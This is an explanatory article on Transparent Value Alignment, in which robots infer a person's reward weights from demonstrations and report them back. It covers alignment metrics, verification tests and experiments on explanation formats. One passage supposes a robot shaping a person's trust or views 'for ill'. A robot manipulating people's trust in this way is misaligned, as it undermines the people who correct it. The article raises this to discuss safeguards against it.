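# Transparent Value Alignment: Robots That Show People the Values They Have Learned

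## The proposal: learning a person's values and reporting back

In Transparent Value Alignment, a robot estimates a person's goals from demonstrations or other teaching, then reports its estimate in a form that lets the person find and correct mistakes. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named the approach in a four-page conference paper, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), and Sanneman developed it at length in a doctoral thesis of the same title (2023). "Value alignment" has many meanings in AI research, but here it means the process by which a robot comes to act on a particular person's goals. The idea of reporting back comes from explainable AI, a branch of research that tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to their users.

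The thesis starts from the observation that people, including experts, often cannot list their objectives completely and accurately, let alone in a form that a planning program can use. A warehouse manager may want a delivery robot to be quick and to keep its distance from workers, but have no idea how many extra minutes of driving one avoided near miss is worth. If the robot infers the answer from the manager's choices, the manager doesn't have to state it, but nobody can see what the robot has inferred.

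### What the robot learns

The robot learns a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a score. It then acts to collect as much score as it can, and in this line of work the reward function stands for the robot's "values". Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, limit themselves to linear reward functions, which have the form

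R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here s is a situation and φ(s) is a list of its features, the quantities the reward function uses, such as minutes spent or distance from people. Each feature has a weight w that sets how much it affects the score. If the weight is negative, more of that feature lowers the score. The score of a whole route is the sum of the scores of the situations along it.

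Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual way to get the weights. It reverses planning by starting from behaviour and working out which reward functions would make that behaviour sensible. One common version assumes that the demonstrator mostly picks good routes and sometimes slips. Given weights w, the probability of picking a route ξ is proportional to exp(β·R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the route's reward under those weights and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best option. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights. It multiplies each one by the probability of the person's actual route under those weights, then rescales so that the total is one, which shifts probability away from weights that make the route unlikely.

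Suppose a warehouse manager's true weights are −1 for each minute of driving and −6 for each time the robot passes close to a worker. The manager teaches the robot at night, in empty aisles. Every route then has zero close passes, so the second term of R is zero, and a weight of −1 per close pass fits the demonstrations as well as −6. More nights like this would not change that, so if the robot started with a guess of −1, it still has that guess when the day shift arrives.

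The robot must now choose between a 4-minute route with one close pass and a 7-minute route with none. The short route's true penalty is 4 + 6 = 10, but the robot calculates it as 4 + 1 = 5. The long route's penalty is 7 either way. The robot therefore takes the short route and passes close to a worker, because its own reward function favors that route.

### Why the teacher needs to see inside

The inference just described treats the demonstrator as someone who does the job well and gives no thought to the learner. People who teach do something cleverer. They choose examples with an eye to what the pupil has not yet grasped. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, turned this into mathematics. Their starting point was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a two-player game in which a human and a robot share one reward function but only the human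 knows it. In their solution the human picks an action with probability proportional to

exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

where θ is the human's true objective, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and Q is the best result that the pair can expect from there on. The important symbol is b, the robot's current belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible objective. The human acts "pedagogically" because the formula takes into account how each action will shift b. The robot is "pragmatic": it updates b on the assumption that the human chose in this way. Each rule refers to the other, and the solution is a point at which the two agree.

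Fisac and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated kitchen. In one example, the human wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot initially believes the dish is salad. The human waits on the second turn, when someone making salad would have added spinach. The pragmatic robot takes the pause as evidence for soup. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning observes the same actions but never infers the dish. With four possible recipes and β set to 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary method.

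The human in that kitchen is simulated by a formula, and the size of the gain depends on how well the simulated human chooses. At β = 2.5, the success rates were 70% and 38%. At β = 1, which describes a very erratic human, they were 29% and 24%, so the advantage nearly disappeared.

To choose an action that teaches the robot well, a person also needs to know the robot's belief, b. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that no one can observe this belief directly. They assume that the person can compute it or infer it from what the robot does, and they treat her errors as part of the noise that β describes. Sanneman and Shah question this assumption in their 2021 paper. They write that keeping track of the robot's beliefs over a whole interaction might be "difficult or intractable in some settings", given the limits of human cognition. They are right to say "some settings", because two recipes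 are easy to keep in mind, but a probability distribution over a dozen weights, revised after every action, would be hard for anyone to track.

The warehouse adds a second reason for doubt, unrelated to mental capacity. In an empty aisle, a robot that assigns a penalty of 1 to a close pass drives identically to one that assigns 6, so even an observer with perfect memory could not tell them apart. Random noise also does not describe the manager's likely mistake very well, because the mistake is biased in one direction. After a week in which the robot never came near anybody because the aisles were empty, the manager may well conclude that it has learned to keep clear, and stop giving the lessons that would have corrected the mistake.

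### The two-way loop

Sanneman and Shah propose that the robot should supply the missing information itself. The person then no longer has to reconstruct the robot's estimate from its conduct. The exchange runs in a circle:

1. The person teaches, for instance by demonstrating a route.
2. The robot infers a reward function from the teaching so far.
3. The robot explains its current reward function to the person.
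4. The person compares the explanation with what they want, finds the gap, and aims the next lesson at it.

In the warehouse, the third step could be a screen that reads "one minute of driving: penalty 1; one close pass: penalty 1". The manager sees, before the day shift arrives, that the robot would accept a close pass to save a minute. For the next lesson, the manager therefore takes the robot to a busy aisle and drives the 7-minute route instead of the 4-minute one.

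One demonstration of the long route gives the robot only a rough idea of the manager's penalty for a close pass. With β set at 1, a demonstrator would take the long route about 12% of the time if the penalty were 1, about 73% if it were 4, and about 95% if it were 6. The demonstration is therefore eight times as probable under 6 as under 1, and a robot that had thought those two equally likely now puts 89% on 6. But the evidence favors 6 over 4 by only 1.3 to 1. If the robot settles on 4, it will get the first choice right but wrongly take the short route when the detour takes 9 minutes, because it counts the short route as 4 + 4 = 8 while the manager counts it as 10. This is why the proposal is a loop, in which one correction narrows the gap and the next explanation shows what remains.

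When a manager sees a wrong number, typing in the right one would be quicker if the interface allows it and the manager knows the number, but the thesis starts from the premise that people often do not know it. In step 4, the manager only has to recognise that a near miss must count for more than a minute, which is easier. In the first choice above, any number over 3 would have sent the robot the right way. Recognising such errors gets harder when there are more features or their meaning is less plain, and Sanneman and Shah concede that people shown a full list of weights may be unable to reason about all of them at once or turn them into a plan. The robot can instead explain itself in other ways, such as by merging features or showing sample routes, and much of the later research compares these methods.

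In their 2021 paper, Sanneman and Shah predict with some confidence that a person who understands where the robot's knowledge falls short will teach more efficiently, and that the team will improve faster. At the time, this was a hypothesis. Their planned experiment tested whether people understand a reward function after an explanation. People need that understanding to teach better, but the experiment would not measure whether their teaching improved.

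### Deciding what to tell whom

A robot could report a great many things about itself, and most of them would be useless to any given person. The thesis takes its method for choosing among them from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines such as aircraft cockpits. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022), which expands a 2020 paper by Sanneman and Shah, adapts a well-known account of situation awareness by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. Endsley distinguished perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. SAFE-AI has a matching level of explanation for each:

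| Level | What the explanation covers | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What the system did or is doing | The robot is taking the 4-minute route |
| 2. Comprehension | Why, in terms of its goals | It counts a close pass as no worse than one minute |
| 3. Projection | What it will do next, or would do if things changed | It would take a clear route only if that cost less than one extra minute |

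Reward functions belong at level 2. To find out which facts a user needs, the designer lists that person's goals, breaks them into sub-goals, writes down the decisions each sub-goal calls for, and asks what information those decisions require at each level. In the framework's own example, a planetary rover works with an engineer who monitors the machine's health and a scientist who looks after the experiments, and each gets only the information their work requires. By the same reasoning, the warehouse manager, who has to correct the robot, needs the weights, while a worker in the aisle mostly needs to know which way it will go.

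Transparent Value Alignment notes in its rover example that a very skilled user may be able to calculate level 3 information from level 2, but that the calculation is often too complex to do by hand or in the time available. The system then has to supply the prediction itself. This matters for the loop because, although anyone can work out the route from the weights when there are two features and two routes, a manager on a real factory floor could read every weight correctly and still not foresee the near miss.

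The framework also covers the risk of telling people too much. It defines mental workload as the relation between the effort a task demands and the effort a person can supply. On this account, people who are already overloaded may not read an explanation, but transparency can also lower workload by saving people from having to work things out themselves. Sanneman's later experiments address which effect is larger.

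Sanneman's thesis proposes future work applying this approach to manufacturing, space exploration, and search-and-rescue planning by mixed teams of people and machines. A study of leading organizations in Europe's industrial robotics business found a need for better robot interfaces and for systems that are easier to program. A robot that learns from demonstrations and then reports what it learned would meet both needs. Sanneman has visited more than 50 factories, according to the notice for a 2024 talk also titled *Transparent Value Alignment*. For space exploration, the thesis draws on observation of daily planning for the Curiosity Mars rover at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Its experiments took place in simpler test domains.

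### Is a reward function what people mean by values?

The proposal makes two assumptions that critics dispute: that a person's values can be expressed as a reward function, and that this function stays the same long enough for a robot to learn it.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, 85 of them in full, and found the definitions, where there were any, "diverse and often shallow". They place Sanneman and Shah among those who treat alignment as coordinating objective functions, citing a 2023 companion paper on measuring alignment, and trace this view to the influence of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. For McKinlay and colleagues, values are abstract and general, goals are what values become in a given context, and preferences rank the options. By these definitions, the penalty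 for a close pass is a preference. The value behind it, perhaps respect for the safety of others, would take a different form in a hospital corridor, and the robot in the example has learned nothing it could apply there.

This criticism describes the proposal correctly, but it isn't fatal, because the proposal is explicitly limited to linear rewards from the outset.

An advantage of this narrowness is that two lists of weights can be compared number by number, which is not possible with a value like "respect for safety". In the same review, McKinlay and colleagues report a severe shortage of tests with human participants, and they name Sanneman and Shah's measurement study as one of only two that had people assess alignment. Their own definition of alignment is also close to the loop. They describe a continuing process with a stage of "calibration", in which people and machines exchange feedback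 and adjust, and they cite *Transparent Value Alignment* when they say that teachers need to understand how a machine has interpreted their feedback.

A harder question in the review is whose values count. Most of the papers it covers align one machine with one person, and technical work tends to neglect which values a machine should learn. The warehouse example has this flaw because the manager decides how much a close pass matters, but it is the worker whom the robot passes. If the manager sincerely considered a near miss no worse than a one-minute delay, the loop would report perfect agreement. SAFE-AI provides for several people around one robot, but it addresses what each of them needs to know, not how to resolve conflicts between what they want.

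In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) challenge the other assumption. They argue that people's objectives "are not static" and that a robot's conduct is one of the things that changes them. Their model splits the state of the world into a task part and a hidden human part, which includes trust, expectations and comfort. The robot earns reward for both progress on the task and the person's satisfaction, so it might deliberately slow down to win back a user's trust. As preliminary support, they had students steer a four-legged robot either "competently" or "incompetently". Observers who did not know which instruction a student had received gave ratings that correlated with it at 0.69.

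That result shows that a robot's movements affect how capable people think it is, which few would dispute, but it does not show that people's goals changed. The formal model is also less radical than the argument around it, since its reward function remains a "fixed mapping" and only the human state that feeds into it varies. The complaint that existing methods send information only from person to machine does not apply to Transparent Value Alignment, where the robot also tells the person what it has learned.

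Still, changing goals cause a problem for the loop. Suppose that after an accident, the manager's penalty for a close pass rises from 6 to 12. The robot's next explanation would reveal the gap, which is an advantage over a robot that learns once and never reports back. But the standard update treats every demonstration as evidence about one unchanging set of weights, so the manager's earlier demonstrations would count against the later ones. The robot would need a way to discount old evidence.

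The robot's influence on the person is more awkward. A manager who reads "close pass: cost 1" every morning may come to find it reasonable. Person and robot would then agree, but no one could tell from the agreement which of them had changed. Tsoi and colleagues recognise a version of this danger in their own design, since a robot that can shape a person's state of mind for good can also do it for ill. They suggest safeguards such as a limit on how fast the robot may change someone's trust. In SAFE-AI, Sanneman and Shah offer a partial answer. They argue that explanations should bring trust into line with what the system can actually do, and should not try to raise it. A robot designed this way would have no reason to present its weights in a flattering light, although even an accurate display can still sway the person who reads it.

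## Measuring whether a person and a robot agree on what matters

To test whether the loop works, researchers have to measure how far apart the two reward functions are. The robot's is easy to inspect because it is a list of numbers. The manager has no such list, which is why the manager teaches by demonstration. Researchers often avoid this problem by simulating a user whose weights they choose, as Fisac and colleagues did in their kitchen task. With a real person, they have to rely on tasks the person can do, such as ranking concerns by importance or picking the better of two routes.

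*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) distinguishes two uses for measures of this kind. They can show how close a robot's reward function is to a person's after the robot has learned from that person, and how close the person's picture of the robot's reward function is to the real one after the robot has explained itself. The second is called "reward understanding". A manager who reads on the screen that the robot counts a close pass as 1 understands the robot perfectly, even though the robot is badly aligned. At this point in the loop, the manager can make a useful correction.

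Testing whether a person understands the robot's reward is easier than testing whether the robot has learned the person's values, because the experimenter can check the person's answers against the reward stored in the robot's memory. The experimenter can check what the robot has learned only against the person's own answers, and a slip in those answers looks just like a mistake by the robot.

### Four assessments

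Sanneman and Shah proposed four assessments in 2021. Two use trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, such as a route from start to goal.

| Assessment | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes in their own words which factors the robot considers and how much each one matters | Features and pairwise rankings that person and robot share, divided by all those that either has |
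| Feature sub-selection | Picks the relevant features from a list that includes decoys, and gives them relative weights | The same |
| Preference elicitation | Chooses the best of several trajectories | Share of correct choices |
| Best demonstration | Produces the trajectory that should be best under the robot's reward function | How close its reward comes to the best possible |

Free-response questions give people no hints, but researchers must turn the answers into features and rankings. Having people choose features from a list avoids that step, and researchers can include decoys to identify people who would tick anything plausible. For preference elicitation, an algorithm picks the trajectories whose comparison should reveal the most about how much weight the person gives each feature.

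In their later experiments, Sanneman and colleagues used a simpler score called feature ranking. Participants put a fixed list of features in order of importance, and the researchers split each order into pairs:

FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

W_H is the set of pairwise rankings in the person's order, and W_GT is the set in the true order ("ground truth"). Suppose the true order is A > B > C and the person answers A > C > B. The true pairs are A > B, A > C and B > C, while the person's are A > B, A > C and C > B. The sets share two of the four distinct pairs, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

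A single swap halves the score here because the wrong pair counts twice, once as a missing match and once as an extra entry in the denominator. With ten features, swapping two neighbours would give a score of 44/46, or about 0.96. Scores from tasks with different numbers of features are therefore hard to compare. Feature ranking also does not account for the size of the weights, so someone who thinks a close pass is worth two minutes gets the same score as someone who thinks it is worth sixty.

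The later formula for best demonstration is

BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξ^H)] / [R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)]

where ξ* is the best possible trajectory, ξ^H is the person's and ξ⁻ is the worst possible, all scored with the true reward function. If, for illustration, they score 10, 7 and −5, the person has lost 3 points out of a possible 15, and BD is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8.

The 2021 version divided by R(ξ*) alone. With the same numbers, it gives 0.7 for the person's trajectory and −0.5 for the worst one, so the scale has no fixed bottom. When rewards are negative, as in the warehouse, it can also rank a wrong route above the best one. The best route there scores −7 and the route with the close pass scores −10, so the wrong route gets 1 − 3/(−7) = 1.43, while the best route gets 1. If the best trajectory scores zero, the formula is undefined. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, a review of how researchers evaluate reward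 learning, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) point out that such ratios need inverting when rewards are negative and normalising when they can have either sign. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst rewards solves these problems, but it requires computing the worst trajectory, which Sanneman and colleagues assume is possible for tasks of limited length.

The new denominator also has a drawback, because the score for a given mistake depends on how bad the alternatives are. If the warehouse has only the two routes, choosing the close pass scores 0 because it is the worst choice available. Adding a much worse route, which takes 20 minutes and has three close passes for a total of −38, raises the score for the same choice to 0.90. People can also score well by guessing. In a task where participants collected coloured samples, Sanneman and colleagues found that some chose the best path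 even after an uninformative explanation.

### Feature alignment and policy alignment

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed adding the two scores about features into one total, the two scores about behaviour into another, and both totals into an overall score, with equal weights throughout. Nobody had yet shown that people's answers divide into these two groups. *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023, *Computers in Human Behavior*) tested this with a human-subject experiment and a factor analysis. Factor analysis is a method for finding scores that rise and fall together across participants and estimating how few underlying quantities could account for the pattern.

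Sanneman and colleagues found two underlying quantities, which Sanneman calls feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's. Policy alignment is how similar their policies are, where a policy is the rule for which action to take in each situation. The scores based on behaviour had weaker loadings, so they tracked the underlying quantities less closely than the scores based on features did. Sanneman and colleagues think this is probably because people who know a reward function must still work out the best behaviour under it. If so, a low policy score may partly reflect poor planning rather than poor understanding.

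In the warehouse example, feature ranking and best demonstration can give opposite scores. Suppose the robot has now learned the right penalties, 1 for a minute and 6 for a close pass. A new supervisor has gathered that a close pass matters more than a minute, but puts its penalty at 2. The supervisor scores a perfect 1 on feature ranking because the order is right. When asked for the best route, however, the supervisor counts the short one as 4 + 2 = 6 and prefers it to the 7-minute detour. If those are the only routes, the supervisor scores 0 on best demonstration.

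A colleague who believes that a close pass matters less than a minute's delay scores 0 on feature ranking. But if the test is set in empty aisles at night, this colleague correctly picks the quickest route and scores 1 on best demonstration. Adding the two scores would make the two supervisors look equally good, although they need different lessons.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora found the same split when they compared a simulated user's weights with a robot's estimate of them. In one example, a robot that steers like a car trades path length against jerky motion, and the user weights both at 0.5. An estimate of 0.4 and 0.6 is as far from the truth as one of 0.6 and 0.4, but which produces the better path depends on the destination. They also proved that unless the estimated weights match the user's exactly, the lost reward can be arbitrarily large, however close the estimate is. This is because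 a planner's behavior can change abruptly as the weights change, as the warehouse robot's does when its penalty for a close pass crosses 3.

A worst-case proof does not show how often this happens, so the researchers also compared randomly drawn weights in three planning problems. The average correlation between closeness of weights and reward earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. Good behaviour in one setting also did not reliably predict good behaviour in another. The average correlations were 0.44 and 0.48 in two of the problems, but 0.80 in the third, where a robot arm served drinks. The problems were fairly simple and involved no live users, but the results give a good reason to measure both kinds of alignment and to ask for demonstrations in more than one layout.

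### When a short test is enough

Someone deciding whether to put a robot to work may need only a yes or a no, not a score. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked when a short "driver's test" can give that answer. They call a robot ε-aligned if, from every starting situation, its policy earns within ε of the best possible reward under the human's reward function. Exact alignment means ε is zero. The robot's weights need not equal the human's, as long as everything the robot might choose is also best for the human.

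The main theorem assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise some reward function, and that this function is linear in features the human shares. An efficient test can then verify exact alignment if the tester can ask for the robot's reward weights, the reward it assigns to particular situations, the total reward it expects from situations and actions, or its preferences between trajectories.

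The test turns each of the human's choices into an inequality. Let m be the robot's penalty for a minute and c its penalty for a close pass. The manager prefers a clear 7-minute route to a 4-minute route with one close pass, so an aligned robot must satisfy 7m < 4m + c, or c > 3m. If the manager would accept the close pass to avoid a 12-minute detour, the robot must also satisfy 4m + c < 12m, or c < 8m. If the warehouse offers no other choices, checking these two inequalities is a complete test. The inequalities must be strict because a robot whose penalties are all zero would satisfy non-strict ones. That robot is indifferent between all routes, so it would drive correctly only by chance.

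A robot with m = 1 and c = 4 passes this test but, as before, chooses wrongly once the clear route takes 9 minutes. Brown and colleagues address this problem with a second theorem, which shows that two specially built test environments are enough to verify ε-alignment across every environment with the same situations and the same human reward function. However, the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire optimal policy in it.

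Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch which action the robot takes, because a robot that acts correctly once may act differently in the same situation next time. The guarantees also require a human who knows their own reward function, which is a more serious obstacle for a real manager. For people who don't know theirs, Brown and colleagues collect preferences between trajectories and build an approximate test from them. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%. A test that misjudges more than a quarter of robots is a weak basis for letting one onto a factory floor, although a pilot study is little evidence of how good such tests could become.

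### Comparing rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also works from preferences, but it gives a degree of agreement instead of a verdict. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by total reward, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

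σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a reward function gives a safe drive 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. They and the reward function rank the other five pairs the same way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

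The coefficient can be calculated without knowing the person's true weights, and it stays the same if all the rewards are multiplied by a positive number. But it can only detect disagreements that the chosen trajectories reveal. If the manager ranks just the 4-minute and 7-minute routes, penalties of 3.1, 6 and 60 for a close pass all get a perfect score of 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend varied trajectories, and in their test domain 12 well-chosen ones gave nearly the same results as 1,200.

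Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that pairwise comparisons may fail to separate very good reward functions from moderately good ones. They instead build a series of steadily better policies, from the behaviour people rejected up to the behaviour they preferred, and check whether a reward function ranks the series correctly. This gives a finer scale, but it assumes that the preferred behaviour comes from an expert who acts optimally, which is not true of a manager who sometimes makes mistakes.

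Muslimani and colleagues tested whether their coefficient helps people choose reward functions in a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The agent in the study lives in a small grid world and tries to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of candidate reward functions. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Their reported workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale adapted from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental effort.

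The gain in accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because the coefficient pointed fairly directly to the right answer. The researchers generated the ranking without an expert, using the agent's time without hunger, and later judged the participants' choices by the same measure.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a harder test. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from a simulated moon landing and marked the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then saw 15 of these pairs and tried to set eight reward weights to match the researcher's choices. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. The groups had only six and five members, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit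 is very uncertain. Participants reported a 30% lower workload with the coefficient.

Even so, participants with the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, against 50 times without it. A single number can show that the weights are wrong, but not which of the eight to change. Two participants in the earlier study liked the version with only the coefficient least because they found it insufficient on its own. Most of the group preferred a version that added a plot of where the two rankings differed, and one participant said it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not".

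## Which explanations people understand, and what effort they cost

The reward designers who wanted a plot as well as a score were willing to read more in order to understand more. Anyone who designs a robot's explanations has to decide how much more to ask people to read for the sake of better understanding. A warehouse robot with two reward weights can simply display them. A display of thirty weights would also be complete and accurate, but a busy manager may learn very little from it.

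### Six types of explanation

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah sorted explanations into six types. Three are feature-space explanations, which list the features and their weights. The other three are policy-space explanations, which show behaviour from which the person must infer the reward function.

Suppose the warehouse robot now has four penalties: 1 for a minute of driving, 1 for a recharging stop, 1 for a close pass and 7 for blocking a fire exit. The manager still thinks the penalty for a close pass should be 6.

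| Explanation | Kind | What the manager might see |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward function | Feature-space | Minute 1, recharging stop 1, close pass 1, blocked exit 7 |
| Subset of features | Feature-space | Blocked exit 7 |
| Abstraction | Feature-space | Efficiency 1, safety 4 (each the average of two penalties) |
| Best and worst trajectories | Policy-space | A map of the 4-minute route past a worker, beside a 20-minute route that blocks an exit |
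| Summary of behaviour in important situations | Policy-space | A clip of the robot at the junction where the short and long routes part |
| Breakdown of each action's value by reward component | Policy-space | Short route: time −4, close passes −1. Long route: time −7, close passes 0 |

Sanneman and Shah predicted that policy-space explanations would do better in complex settings. They had good reason to, because working out a plan from a list of weights gets harder with each added feature. Watching a clip of the robot driving past a worker requires no arithmetic, and a manager who would have taken the other route sees at once that something is wrong.

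The argument against using behaviour to explain a robot's weights is that different weights can produce the same behaviour. The robot's choice of the short route shows only that its penalty for a close pass is below 3, so it could be 0, 1 or 2.9. With two features, one such choice limits how they trade off against each other, but with ten it gives a single inequality with ten unknowns, which many reward functions satisfy. The person watching has to do inverse reinforcement learning in their head, which also gets harder with every feature.

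### The 2022 experiments

Sanneman and Shah tested the types of explanation in human-subject experiments, published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* as *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They compared explanations of reward functions with fewer and more features, and measured how well people understood the reward and how much effort it took.

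More features meant higher workload and poorer understanding. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity. However, full or nearly full information also raised their workload, which suggests that designers would save people little effort by cutting one or two items from a long list. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct information. In the most complex settings, they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

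The prediction was therefore wrong, at least for reward understanding. The two approaches that did best both describe features, and they still did best in the complex settings where showing behaviour was expected to help.

Part of that lead may come from the way researchers measure understanding. Two of the four assessments that Sanneman and Shah had proposed ask people to name features and say how much each one counts. Someone who has just read a list of features and weights can nearly copy out the answer, while someone who has watched a robot drive has to work it out. This would not make the result wrong, since a manager who needs to correct a weight has to know which one is off. But the clip might be more useful to a worker who only needs to know where the robot will go next.

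An independent experiment on the breakdown by reward component also gave a weak result. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested how well 124 people without expertise in AI understood a program playing a simple strategy game. The explanations used bars showing how much of each type of reward the program expected, saliency maps highlighting the parts of the screen it focused on, or both. Only the combination gave a statistically significant improvement over the control group. With about 31 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the bars alone. Still, it gives no reason to think that policy-space explanations did badly in 2022 by chance.

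### More tasks and more robots

People usually have other work to do when they receive an explanation, so Sanneman's thesis adds experiments on two further kinds of complexity. Task complexity is the number of tasks the person must perform at once when the explanation arrives. Team complexity is the number of robots or other agents that share the work.

These results and the experiments on features suggest that direct and complete information about the reward helps people understand it but adds to their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but their success depended on choosing groups that suited the domain, the context and the user.

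More surprisingly, participants rated scenarios with more agents more favourably, even though more robots might seem harder to keep track of. Sanneman suggests that several simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than one complicated plan. For example, a warehouse could have one robot that delivers parts, collects empty boxes and recharges in between, or three robots with one job each. The manager can describe each of the three in a sentence. However, these ratings were subjective, and people can like an arrangement without understanding it any better.

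Earlier studies had mixed results on whether explanations add to workload. Sanneman and colleagues cite some in which transparency reduced workload by giving people information they needed, some in which it increased workload, and some in which it made little difference. The 2022 results suggest one reason for these differences, since the same reward function could be more or less tiring to learn about depending on how the researchers presented it.

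The person's other tasks may also be a reason. The multiple resource model, a widely used account of workload, divides mental capacity into separate pools, partly by the form in which information arrives. Under this model, a manager who is watching the aisles might handle a spoken explanation more easily than another screen.

### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

Making abstractions by hand, as in the 2022 experiments, is slow and can go badly wrong. In the table above, the group "safety" has an average penalty of 4. A manager who takes this as the penalty for a close pass will conclude that the robot prefers the 7-minute detour, since it does so whenever that penalty is above 3. In fact the penalty for a close pass is 1, so the robot will take the short route. The grouping looks sensible, but it hides the penalty that the manager needs to correct.

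Sanneman, Tucker and Shah looked for a way to generate groups automatically and to say exactly what each grouping loses. They used the information bottleneck, a method from information theory for compressing data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. It looks for groups Z that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

X is the original detail, Y is the reward and Z is the group that represents X. The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits that the groups keep about the reward, and the second, complexity, is the number of bits they keep about the original detail. Here β sets the weight of the penalty on complexity, so a higher β gives fewer and broader groups. It is unrelated to the β that described a demonstrator's reliability.

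Everyday language involves a similar trade-off. "Crimson" describes a shade more precisely than "red", but a vocabulary with such fine distinctions has more words to learn. Sanneman and colleagues cite research showing that the colour words of many languages are close to the best possible compromise between precision and vocabulary size. They therefore had some reason to hope that groups built in the same way would suit human readers.

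In place of informativeness, they judged the finished groups by distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the group alone:

D = (1/N) Σ (predicted reward − true reward)²

The best prediction for a group is the average reward of its members. Distortion is the more natural measure here because, unlike informativeness, it depends on the size of an error. Mistaking a reward of 1 for 0.67 is much less serious than mistaking it for −1.

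One of their test cases is small enough to work through. It is a 5×5 grid in which one square has a reward of 1, and the reward drops by 0.33 with each step away from it, counting steps up, down and sideways. The researchers call it the Manhattan grid, since the distance is like the one a taxi drives around city blocks. If every square is equally likely and belongs to one region, complexity is the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over the regions, where p is a region's share of the squares. Some possible maps of this grid compare as follows:

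| Map of the grid | Regions | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one region | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Squares within two steps of the best one, and the rest | 2 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Squares within two steps, three or four steps, and beyond | 3 | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| Vertical strips | 5 | 2.32 | 0.11 |
| One region for each level of reward | 7 | 2.54 | 0 |

Extra detail helps only if it matches the pattern of the reward. The map with strips is more than twice as complex as the two-region map but less accurate, because its strips run across that pattern.

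The same measures show why the grouping in the warehouse is bad. If the four penalties are treated like squares on the grid, grouping them by topic, as efficiency and safety, keeps 1 bit and has a distortion of 4.5. Grouping the three penalties of 1 together and leaving the blocked exit by itself keeps only 0.81 bits but has no distortion. It also shows the manager that a close pass counts the same as a minute. But nobody has a word for the group "minutes, recharging stops and close passes", while "safety" is easy to read. A coloured map of a grid avoids this problem because its regions don't need names.

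### The grid study

To test whether complexity and distortion predict anything about people, Sanneman and colleagues had to vary the two separately. They couldn't do this with the best maps alone, because those become more accurate as they become more complex. So they generated some maps from the true reward and others from a square's horizontal or vertical position, which produces strips. They used five levels of complexity for each of these three types, which gave them 15 maps with between one and eight regions.

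Each participant saw one map of the Manhattan grid and one of a random grid, where each square's reward was a random number between −1 and 1. With each map in view, they ranked the squares by importance, which gave a feature-ranking score. They then marked the best route from one corner to the opposite corner, which gave a best-demonstration score, and answered the six workload questions of the NASA Task Load Index. Fifty-one people recruited online completed the survey. The researchers excluded six for incomplete answers or failed attention checks.

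| Spearman correlation | Random grid | Manhattan grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
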